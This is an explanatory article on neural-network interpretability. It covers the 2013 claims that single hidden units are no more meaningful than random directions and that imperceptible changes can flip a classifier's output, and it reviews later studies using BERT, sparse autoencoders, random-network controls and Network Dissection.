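# The meaning of single hidden units and the discontinuity of deep neural networks

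## What a hidden unit is, and the two claims made in 2013

A deep neural network is a function with very many adjustable weights, which are set by training on examples. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixels of a photograph and computes a score for each label on a fixed list. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the scores. These are the hidden units, and no programmer chose their roles. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made two claims about such networks. One was that a single hidden unit in the upper layers carries no more meaning than a random mixture of units. The other was that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can completely change the network's answer. Both claims started long lines of research, and in 2026 the claim about units was disputed again, this time for language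 models.

### Layers, units and directions

Most of the networks discussed here consist of layers that run one after another. In the notation of *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), a layer computes σ(Wx + b). It multiplies the incoming list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each result separately. A common σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number that comes out is one hidden unit, which papers on language models usually call a neuron. The activation vector φ(x) is the list of all the unit values in one layer for an input x.

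In a layer with only two units, one image might give the activation vector φ(x) = (3, 1) and another (1, 3). A direction v assigns a fixed weight to each unit, and its value on an image is the dot product of φ(x) and v, which is the sum of each unit's activation times its weight. The direction (1, 0) has the value 3 on the first image and 1 on the second, the same as the first unit's activations. Directions like this one, with a weight of 1 on one unit and 0 on every other, make up the natural basis. The direction (0.6, 0.8) mixes the two units. Its value is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 on the first image and 3.0 on the second, so it ranks the images in the opposite order from (1, 0).

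A random direction is one whose weights a researcher draws at random. It serves as a control, because if random mixtures of units are as easy to interpret as the units themselves, then the meaning people find in a unit does not depend on its being a single unit. One late layer of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has 4,096 units and infinitely many other directions to test.

### When rotating the units changes nothing

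Whether single units deserve special attention depends first on the arithmetic around them. Suppose the two-unit layer applies no nonlinear function and the next layer computes a single output with weights (2, 1). The first image then gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the second gives 5. We can rotate the layer by replacing its two units with new ones along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first image's activation vector becomes (2.6, −1.8). If we rotate the next layer's weights in the same way, from (2, 1) to (2, −1), the output is 2 × 2.6 + (−1) × (−1.8), which is still 7. The second image still gives 5.

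The same trick works for every input and any number of units. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, write it as W₂W₁x = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, where O is any rotation. Replacing W₁ with OW₁ and W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ therefore leaves the function unchanged. In a purely linear network, then, a given unit could stand for almost anything, and its meaning would depend on which of many equivalent networks training happened to reach.

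*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of how reading units one at a time can mislead. A linear network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and the answer is "true" when the layer's two units add up to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the units hold −0.34 and 0.94. An investigator who guesses that the first unit stores the first input can test this by overwriting that unit with its value on the input (1, 1), about 0.60. If the guess were right, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1 and answer "true". But the units add up to about 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the units back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that each equal one of the inputs, and the same test succeeds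 on these coordinates. The network therefore stores the two inputs separately, but along directions that match neither unit.

With a ReLU, rotating the layer can change the network's output in a way that later weights can't correct. In the original two-unit layer all the values are positive, so adding a ReLU makes no difference and the first image still gives 7. In the rotated layer, the ReLU turns (2.6, −1.8) into (2.6, 0), and the output falls to 5.2. A second image, with the activation vector (2.2, 1.6), gives 6 in the original network. Its vector rotates to (2.6, −0.8), which the ReLU also turns into (2.6, 0). Both images now have the same activations, so no choice of later weights can give 7 for one and 6 for the other.

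Some changes to the hidden units still leave the network's output unchanged. One can reorder the units along with their outgoing weights, or double a unit's output and halve its outgoing weights. According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), reordering and rescaling are the only such changes that work for a ReLU, and only reordering works for GELU and SiLU, two smoother relatives of the ReLU.

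*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture singles it out in this way. Language models contain spaces with and without a privileged basis. Their layers include multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose neurons form a privileged basis because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, has no such function, so there is no obvious reason to single out its individual coordinates. According to the paper, a privileged basis encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will.

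Brown and colleagues tested whether the point holds in a trained network, where later layers might learn to compensate. They used a small image classifier that scored 92% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. They applied a random rotation to the first layer before its nonlinear function, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not compensate for the rotations. The error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers kept random, untrained weights, and it rose more when the frozen layer was deeper.

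So the choice of units matters a lot to the computation, but this doesn't show that there is one correct choice. The same researchers trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and matched up their units as well as they could. At nearly every width, the trained networks matched each other less closely than untrained ones did. The rotation experiment doesn't establish anything about meaning either, because it measures what later layers can do with a unit. Those layers could need a unit even if it responds to a mixture of things that no person could describe.

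### Features, mixed units and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether in one unit or along a direction. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and settle for a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, which requires that activity along a feature both predict the presence of a concept and affect what the network does about that concept. The simplest way to look for such an effect is ablation, which means setting a unit's activation to zero or to its average and measuring what changes.

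A polysemantic unit responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. For example, a two-unit layer could represent three features in directions 120 degrees apart, but each feature, when active, would also disturb the readings of the other two. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since units can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature.

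If features lie along directions, the standard tool for finding those directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on activation vectors collected from one place in the original network. An encoder converts each activation vector h into a much longer list of coefficients z. For a layer of 512 units and an expansion factor of 8, the list has 4,096 entries. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions, ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with one direction for each coefficient. In the basic version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second drives most coefficients to zero, so that each input uses only a few directions, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Counting the nonzero coefficients would be a more direct penalty, but the count has a slope of zero almost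 everywhere, and training depends on slopes. Each direction dᵢ must also have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking all its coefficients and stretching the directions to match, without using fewer of them. After training, researchers collect the inputs on which a given coefficient is large and try to name what they share. The method has a known bias, because penalising the size of the coefficients can make a coefficient too low even when its feature is plainly present.

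### The claim about units

Researchers suspected long before 2013 that meaning might not sit in single units. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called the simplest scheme, one computing element for each thing to be represented, a local representation. They remarked that many people had assumed it was the best scheme because it is so natural. The alternative is to represent each thing by a pattern over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. Paul Smolensky developed this idea in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In Geiger and colleagues' summary of his proposal, the patterns are linear combinations of units, and an observer may be able to read them only in a basis that does not line up with the units.

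Neuroscience has its own version of the argument. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recounts that the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, began as a joke. Even the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

Computer vision researchers began interpreting numbers one at a time when engineers still designed their systems' inputs by hand. Each number, such as a count in a colour histogram, had a meaning its designer had chosen. When learned networks replaced those systems, several groups kept interpreting units individually. They picked a unit, found the images that activated it most, and described what those images had in common. Szegedy and colleagues objected that this method assumes the units of the last feature layer form a distinguished basis, one that is especially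 useful for extracting meaning.

To inspect unit i, a researcher looks for the images x, from a set the network was not trained on, that give the largest values of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ is the natural basis direction for that unit. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, in both a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, and judged the resulting images to be just as closely related to one another. They concluded that the bulk of the semantic information is in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units. They also took the result to cast doubt on a hopeful conjecture of the time, that training sorts the separate causes of variation in images into separate units.

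Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that excited a single unit had visible properties in common. They claimed only that units are no easier to interpret than random directions. That would be false if units proved easier, even if many of them were still hard to interpret. The claim is about the upper layers and has little bearing on the early ones.

The paper's second argument is an analogy with word vectors, and it is weaker than it looks. A word vector is a list of numbers that a network learns for each word. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had shown that directions among these vectors capture relations between words. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Rotating every vector in the same way changes the individual coordinates but preserves sums and distances, so this arithmetic still works. Szegedy and colleagues inferred that single coordinates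 of word vectors are unlikely to mean anything, and presented their own finding about images as a similar conclusion.

The inference is sound for word vectors. Elhage and colleagues also note that transforming the vectors and applying the inverse to the weights that follow gives an identical model. But AlexNet's hidden layers apply a ReLU to every unit, so rotating their activations in the same way would generally change what the model computes. This doesn't refute the claim, because units can form a privileged basis without being more meaningful than other directions. However, the claim gets little support from the analogy with word vectors and rests almost entirely on the comparison of images.

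### The claim about stability

The other claim concerns the whole path from input to output. Szegedy and colleagues reported that an imperceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. Starting from images that a network classified correctly, they searched for slight alterations that would produce a wrong answer, and found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The finding contradicts what they described as a common assumption about classifiers, that every altered image within some small radius of a training image still gets a high probability of the correct class. The assumption seems reasonable because an imperceptible change does not alter what a photograph shows. Random noise of similar size seldom causes such errors, so the alteration has to be specifically chosen. Other networks also misclassified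 many of the altered images, including some networks trained on entirely different images.

They measured how slight an alteration is by its distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If every pixel changes by 0.01, the distortion is 0.01. The ordinary geometric length of the change is the distortion multiplied by the square root of the number of values in the image. A distortion of 0.01 therefore gives a length of 0.28 for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, but about 3.9 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel. So a change too small to see in any single pixel can still be fairly long in the space of images.

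The abstract describes the networks' mappings as "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent", a phrase that has caused some confusion. A function is continuous at a point if its output changes by as little as you like whenever the input change is small enough. A step from 0 to 1 is discontinuous at the jump. A straight line that rises 1,000 units for each unit of input is continuous, even though changing the input by 0.001 changes the output by 1. The Lipschitz constant measures how steep a continuous function can be. It is the smallest number L such that ‖f(x) − f(x + r)‖ ≤ L‖r‖ for every input x and every change r. It is 1,000 for the steep line and √5, or about 2.24, for the output weights (2, 1) used earlier, because √5 is the length of that pair of weights.

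By this standard the networks are continuous, because matrix multiplication and ReLUs are continuous and a chain of continuous steps is continuous. Szegedy and colleagues derive a finite bound on L for the whole network by multiplying the bounds for its layers, in a part of the paper where they use the word "unstability". "Discontinuous" therefore has to mean very steep. The predicted label does jump from one class to the next, as it must somewhere in any classifier with more than one label. It was surprising that a jump lay so close to practically every image.

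The paper suggests near its end that adversarial examples might be extremely rare and yet dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. This suggestion is also best read loosely, because it cannot be literally true. If one label has a strictly higher score than all the others on some image, continuity guarantees a ball around that image in which the label does not change, although the ball may be smaller if the network is steeper.

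## Looking at the inputs that excite a unit most

The 2013 claim about units rests on a comparison of images that takes two lines to write down. For unit i, Szegedy and colleagues looked for

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all images x in I,

and for a random direction v they looked for

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over all images x in I.

Here I is the set of held-out images, and "arg max" picks out the image with the largest value of the expression that follows. In practice they took several images at or near the maximum, set them in a row, and looked for shared properties.

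### The 2013 pictures

They began with a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and used its test images as I. The paper shows a row of images for each of four units and four random directions. According to the captions, one unit is "sensitive to lower round stroke", another responds to a diagonal straight stroke, and a third responds to either an upper round stroke or a lower straight one. One random direction responds to a lower left loop, another to a round stroke at the top, and a third to either an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. It would be hard to tell the units from the random directions without the captions. They then repeated the experiment on AlexNet with the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and again judged the rows for both units and random directions to be meaningful.

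These rows of pictures are the whole result. Szegedy and colleagues give no score for how much the images in a row have in common. They used no raters blind to the rows' origin, and they print no rows of randomly chosen images for comparison. They also don't explain how they picked the rows, although they state that they chose their printed AlexNet adversarial examples strictly at random.

The missing rows of random images probably matter more for photographs than for digits. Ten random digits will rarely share a stroke in the same place, so the MNIST rows must reflect something in the network. A determined viewer can often find something in common among a few random photographs, such as an outdoor setting or a round object.

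### Four clean units and one mixed direction

The test also has a more basic problem, which better controls would not have fixed. Suppose a layer has four units that are as meaningful as units can be. Each responds to exactly one concept: unit 1 to dogs, unit 2 to cars, unit 3 to flowers and unit 4 to bridges. Each image shows one of these concepts. The matching unit takes a value between 0 and 1, depending on how clearly the image shows the concept, and the other units stay at 0.

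On a dog image, the mixed direction v = (0.9, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has a value of 0.9 times the activation of unit 1. Its value is at most zero on a car image, 0.2 on a flower image and 0.1 on a bridge image. Any dog image that activates unit 1 above 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, therefore outranks every car, flower and bridge image. If the collection has at least ten such dog images, the top ten images for v are all dogs, and they are the same as the top ten for unit 1, in the same order.

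The mixture is visible only at lower values, which the test doesn't cover. A value of 0.09, for example, could come from a dog image with unit 1 at 0.1, a flower image with unit 3 at 0.45, or a bridge image with unit 4 at 0.9.

Other choices of v work the same way. In such a layer, the concept with the largest positive weight always ranks first, and the other weights only determine how strongly it must be present to rank above the next concept. In a real layer with thousands of random weights, the largest is only slightly larger than the next, so the top images will clearly share one concept only if they excite the unit with the largest weight almost to its limit. Photographs also contain many things at once, and several concepts with moderate weights can together outweigh one with a large weight. The example therefore doesn't predict how often random directions will look coherent in a real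 network.

The top images for a random direction can look coherent even in a layer where single units are special. The 2013 pictures are therefore compatible both with the claim that Szegedy and colleagues drew from them and with its opposite. Top images are also weak evidence in defense of single units, because a coherent row doesn't show that a unit responds to only one thing.

Later researchers who looked at more directions did see a difference between single units and random directions. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that excite parts of a network, reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but "at a lower rate than basis directions", meaning single units. The article bases this on experience and gives no figures, but the claim agrees with Network Dissection, a test from the same year that scored units and rotated units against labelled concepts.

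Even if units are more meaningful than random directions, other directions may be more meaningful than units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched convolutional networks for meaningful directions and found some that were more intuitively meaningful than single neurons.

### Sentences that excite BERT

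Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the 2013 comparison on language and added most of the missing controls. They fed BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and a sample of online novels. For each sentence they kept the final-layer vector of the marker that BERT places at the start of its input. That vector has 768 coordinates, which they call neurons.

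They then collected sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the top ten for a coordinate in one of the collections, some held the top ten for a random direction, and the rest were random draws. Two annotators looked for a shared property in each set, such as a topic, a repeated phrase or even sentence length. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether the set was top sentences or random ones.

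Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for coordinates (80%), 27 of the 33 sets for random directions (82%), and 4 of the 29 random sets (14%). They disagreed on 8% of the coordinates, 18% of the random directions, and 38% of the random sets. When there was a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for coordinates and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sets.

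The gap between top sentences and random ones is far too large to be due to chance, but the near-tie between coordinates and random directions is less certain. With samples of 25 and 33, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points either way, so a modest advantage for coordinates could have been missed. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The two groups also drew on the four collections in different proportions, but this matters little, since weighting the collections equally gives rates of 78% and 79%.

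The "illusion" in the paper's title appeared when the collection of text changed. On Quora, the sentences that most excited neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Any one of these lists would have persuaded a reader that the neuron had a clear meaning. On average, the annotated neurons showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

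Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the arrangement of the vectors. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, so each collection occupies its own region of the space. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences farthest out in some direction are therefore often neighbours, which is why they resemble each other. In a different collection, the sentences farthest out in the same direction are a different group because they come from another region.

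To test this, they measured how closely the distances among a direction's top sentences matched the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the full space. The match was better for directions in which annotators had found meaning (a score of 0.026) than for the others (0.010). Both scores are low, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0004). The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 in 25.

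This account also plausibly explains the 2013 pictures. A trained classifier has to bring images of the same class close together in its upper layers, because the final scores depend on those activations. The images farthest out in almost any direction therefore tend to come from one class or a few related ones, whether or not the direction itself represents anything.

The BERT study did find that some neurons track something consistent across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection by a neuron's value, cut it into five equal parts, and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one part to the next. In a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with the 1.7% expected from random ordering. The trend held in all four collections for 1.9% of the pairs, which would almost never happen by chance.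 But a neuron's ten top sentences are a poor way to find out what it tracks, since they usually have other things in common too.

The tie between coordinates and random directions may not hold in other networks, because the coordinates come from BERT's final vector. This vector is a running total that the model normalises and then rescales coordinate by coordinate. The rescaling distinguishes the coordinates slightly, but no ReLU or similar function acts on each of them separately, so they form a much weaker privileged basis than the neurons inside BERT's MLPs. A tie is roughly what one would expect there, even if units behind a ReLU were special. AlexNet's hidden units do sit behind ReLUs, so the BERT result lends little support to what Szegedy and colleagues claimed about them. The warning about changing the collection applies more widely, because it concerns the practice of reading meaning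 from top examples.

### Predicting which image excites a unit

People asked whether a set of images has something in common may imagine a shared feature, so a stricter test is whether they can use what they noticed to make a prediction. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) introduced an experiment in which participants study reference images for a unit, then see two new photographs and choose the one that excites the unit strongly. Participants were right 92% of the time with natural photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images generated to excite the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. Without any references they were close to chance, so the two new photographs alone were not enough to identify the answer.

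*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the experiment to 767 units in nine image models, with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people recruited online. For each unit, participants saw nine images that excited it most and nine that excited it least. The two new photographs also came from the extremes, to make the task as easy as possible. With natural reference images, participants were right about 80% of the time in all nine models. They did no better on the newest models than on GoogLeNet, the oldest, although the newest were much larger and more accurate.

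In two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most exciting photograph with one from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and the least exciting one with a correspondingly less extreme choice. This small change lowered participants' scores sharply when the reference images were natural, and nearly to chance when they were synthetic. Photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles made the task harder still. Units that people understood well with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy to understand with less extreme ones.

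A unit could respond to one thing at its peak and something else at moderate levels, which would arguably make the harder task unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single hump with a smooth tail and no separate cluster of strongly exciting images. This makes a sharp switch less likely, but it doesn't rule out a gradual change in what the unit responds to, as happens with the mixed direction in the four-unit example. Either way, a description based on the top images covers only a small part of what the unit does.

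These experiments show that people can learn something about single units that helps them with new images, which the 2013 pictures did not show. But they tested only units, so they can't show that units are better than random directions. The direction v from the four-unit example would easily pass the same test. Suppose the four concepts are equally common and their activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then even an image at the 85th percentile of v is a dog, and one at the 15th percentile is a car. A participant who had seen the reference images would answer correctly in the hardest version of the task and would conclude that v is a dog detector. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that scores above chance show that reading units one by one is not entirely misguided, but that other coding schemes remain possible. Settling this requires giving random directions the same test, as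 researchers did for language-model neurons in 2026.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such controls more generally. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity was significantly related to the photographs. The software had tested a great many spots separately without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

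The article uses "dead salmon" in a narrow sense, to mean running a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still getting an explanation. Its example is a BERT model with random weights, which can't have learned anything about film reviews. Several correlations between the model's activations and whether a review is positive still pass the usual 5% threshold. A standard correction for the number of tests should remove such weak correlations. In harder cases, the effects are large compared with chance but no larger than those the same method finds in a random network. The correction won't help there, so the researcher has to run the random network for comparison.

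A null control can randomise all the weights, which tests whether a finding depends on training, or randomly rotate a layer's activations, which tests whether it depends on the particular units. The random directions that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 are a control of the second kind. They had no control for training, so their pictures can't show whether the network learned the shared strokes or whether similar images would have clustered together without training.

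These controls take little compute, at least for methods that don't need retraining. A simple test compares the real score with the scores of B random versions, and its smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so twenty random versions are enough to get below the conventional 0.05 threshold.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, passing such a test is a low bar. It shows that a method has picked up something the random version lacks, but several incompatible explanations might pass equally well. The article calls this non-identifiability and considers it the deeper problem. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. One could defend the 2013 pictures as exploratory, although the 2013 paper's abstract states its conclusion about units as a finding.

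### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

In recent years, researchers have raised the same worry about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which came into use partly because single units were so hard to interpret. People usually judge an SAE feature by the texts that activate it most, much as they once judged a unit by the images that activated it most. A language model now often writes the feature's description.

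In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) controlled for training by comparing trained models with three untrained versions. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For the first untrained version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second was the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each word or word fragment as it enters and leaves the model. The third was the model before its first training step. They trained separate SAEs on the residual stream of the trained models and of each untrained version.

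They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A large language model read the texts that excited a feature and wrote a description of it. The model then read more texts with some words or fragments marked, and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 means guessing. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in smaller models. The result for smaller models fits an earlier study, in which such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

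In another control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every word, even when a word was repeated. Scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the untrained models' scores come from their input vectors, which are the same each time a word occurs. An SAE can therefore find directions in a random network that respond to a particular word, and "activates on the word 'the'" accurately describes such a feature.

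They checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, a difference that the scores did not reflect. This increase is what one would expect if later layers combine words into more abstract properties.

A random transformer is therefore an imperfect control. It contains no learned concepts, but it does carry the identity of each word, so an SAE that finds single-word features in it may be describing it correctly. Heap and colleagues allow for this reading. They object to taking a high average score as proof of learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

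### Sparse autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, where each activation vector has 2,304 numbers, and an SAE with 73,728 directions. In the first baseline, the decoder's directions, which the SAE adds up to rebuild the activation vector, were random and fixed. In the second, they started out random and could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, and the SAE learned only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

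The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The interpretability score is again the accuracy of a language model that uses a written description to predict which texts activate a feature. Probing takes the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well it does so. Causal editing swaps some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model moves Paris to Japan while still giving French as its language. The three pairs don't all come from the same baseline, since each one uses whichever baseline did best. Separating the baselines gives a more mixed picture, here for one common type of SAE:

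| Version of the SAE | Share of variance explained | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An SAE with completely fixed random directions does nearly as well as the trained SAE at probing but much worse at causal editing and reconstruction. Only the version whose directions can move matches the trained SAE on editing. Across all the models and layers with repeated runs, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so "match" is too strong a word for many of these results.

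The baseline that does best is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions can't line up with real features, because the chance that a given feature has a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They are right about close alignment, but a direction d can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r and still move a long way towards a feature f. If f is perpendicular to r, then d = 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The constraint therefore leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened it to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, which helps their case, though even then a direction can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its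 start.

The version with a random encoder comes closest to the 2013 experiment. Each of its features is active when the activation vector's value along a fixed random direction is high enough, so the texts that excite it most are essentially the top texts for that direction. About 30% of these features had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the average for the fully trained SAE was 0.90. Some random directions are interpretable by this measure, as Szegedy and colleagues found, but learned directions are interpretable far more often. The test is stricter than theirs because it includes texts that excite the feature only weakly. However, it doesn't compare random directions with single units, and the activations come from the residual stream, where there is no special reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful.

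The number of features is a simpler explanation for the probing result. Among 73,728 features, some will separate positive from negative reviews by chance, even if their directions were never trained. A good score for the best feature therefore reflects the number of features as much as their quality.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They made each vector of 100 numbers by adding a few of 3,200 random feature directions, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 directions to learn. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of them found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in real text, that type found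 43% and the rest found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well with the wrong directions, but nobody knows how often this happens in a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

For some networks, researchers know some of the features the network should represent. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare these random controls with an earlier study of transformers trained on the moves of chess games. Such a network never sees a board, but it has to keep track of the pieces to predict legal moves, so researchers can check an SAE's features against the actual position. On a measure of how well single features picked out properties of the board, the best SAEs scored 0.48 on the trained network and 0.11 on a random network of the same design. When the researchers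 rebuilt the whole board from the features, the scores were 0.85 for the trained network and 0.01 for the random one. Using a random network lowered these scores far more than it lowered the description scores in a large language model, which barely changed and could not be checked against a right answer.

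## Matching units to labelled concepts

With chess, researchers can check a feature against the actual board. They can also check features against photographs, if people first label what the photographs show. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used such labels to build a test of single units, which they applied to the 2013 claim. The test scores a unit over a whole collection of images, so nobody has to judge whether a row of pictures has something in common.

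### How Network Dissection scores a unit

The method applies to convolutional layers, where each unit computes the same function at many positions in the image. A unit's output for one image is therefore a grid of numbers, called an activation map, which shows where the unit is active.

The labels come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from several existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

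For each unit k, they find the threshold Tₖ that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark every pixel where the map reaches Tₖ. These pixels form the mask Mₖ(x), and L꜀(x) is the set of pixels in image x with the label c. The overlap score, or intersection over union (IoU), is

IoU = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|.

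The numerator is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them. Both sums run over all images that have labels of the same kind as c.

Suppose there are three images and the concept is "dog". In the first, the dog covers 20 pixels and the mask covers 15, with 10 pixels in both and 25 in at least one. In the second, the dog covers 30 pixels and the mask covers only 5 of those, so 5 are in both and 30 are in at least one. The third has no dog, but the mask covers 5 pixels of a sofa, so none are in both and 5 are in at least one. The score is the total number of pixels in both divided by the total in at least one, which is (10 + 5 + 0) / (25 + 30 + 5) = 15/60, or 0.25.

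A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If it scores above 0.04 for several concepts, it is labelled with the highest-scoring one. A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for, so ten dog units count once.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 cut-off surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best example units reach only about 0.30. If the mask and the concept are equally large, a score of 0.04 means that less than 8% of each overlaps the other. But the 0.5% threshold also keeps scores low. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a mask that covers 0.5% and lies entirely inside the concept still scores only 0.1. A randomly placed mask of that size would score about 0.005, so a unit that scores 0.04 outlines the concept poorly but matches it much better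 than chance.

A unit with a low score can still be useful for telling images apart. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that scored only 0.09 for "airplane", in a network trained to classify scenes without any airplane labels. On ImageNet photographs, a threshold on this unit's peak activation alone separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, with the two groups weighted equally.

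### Rotating the layer by degrees

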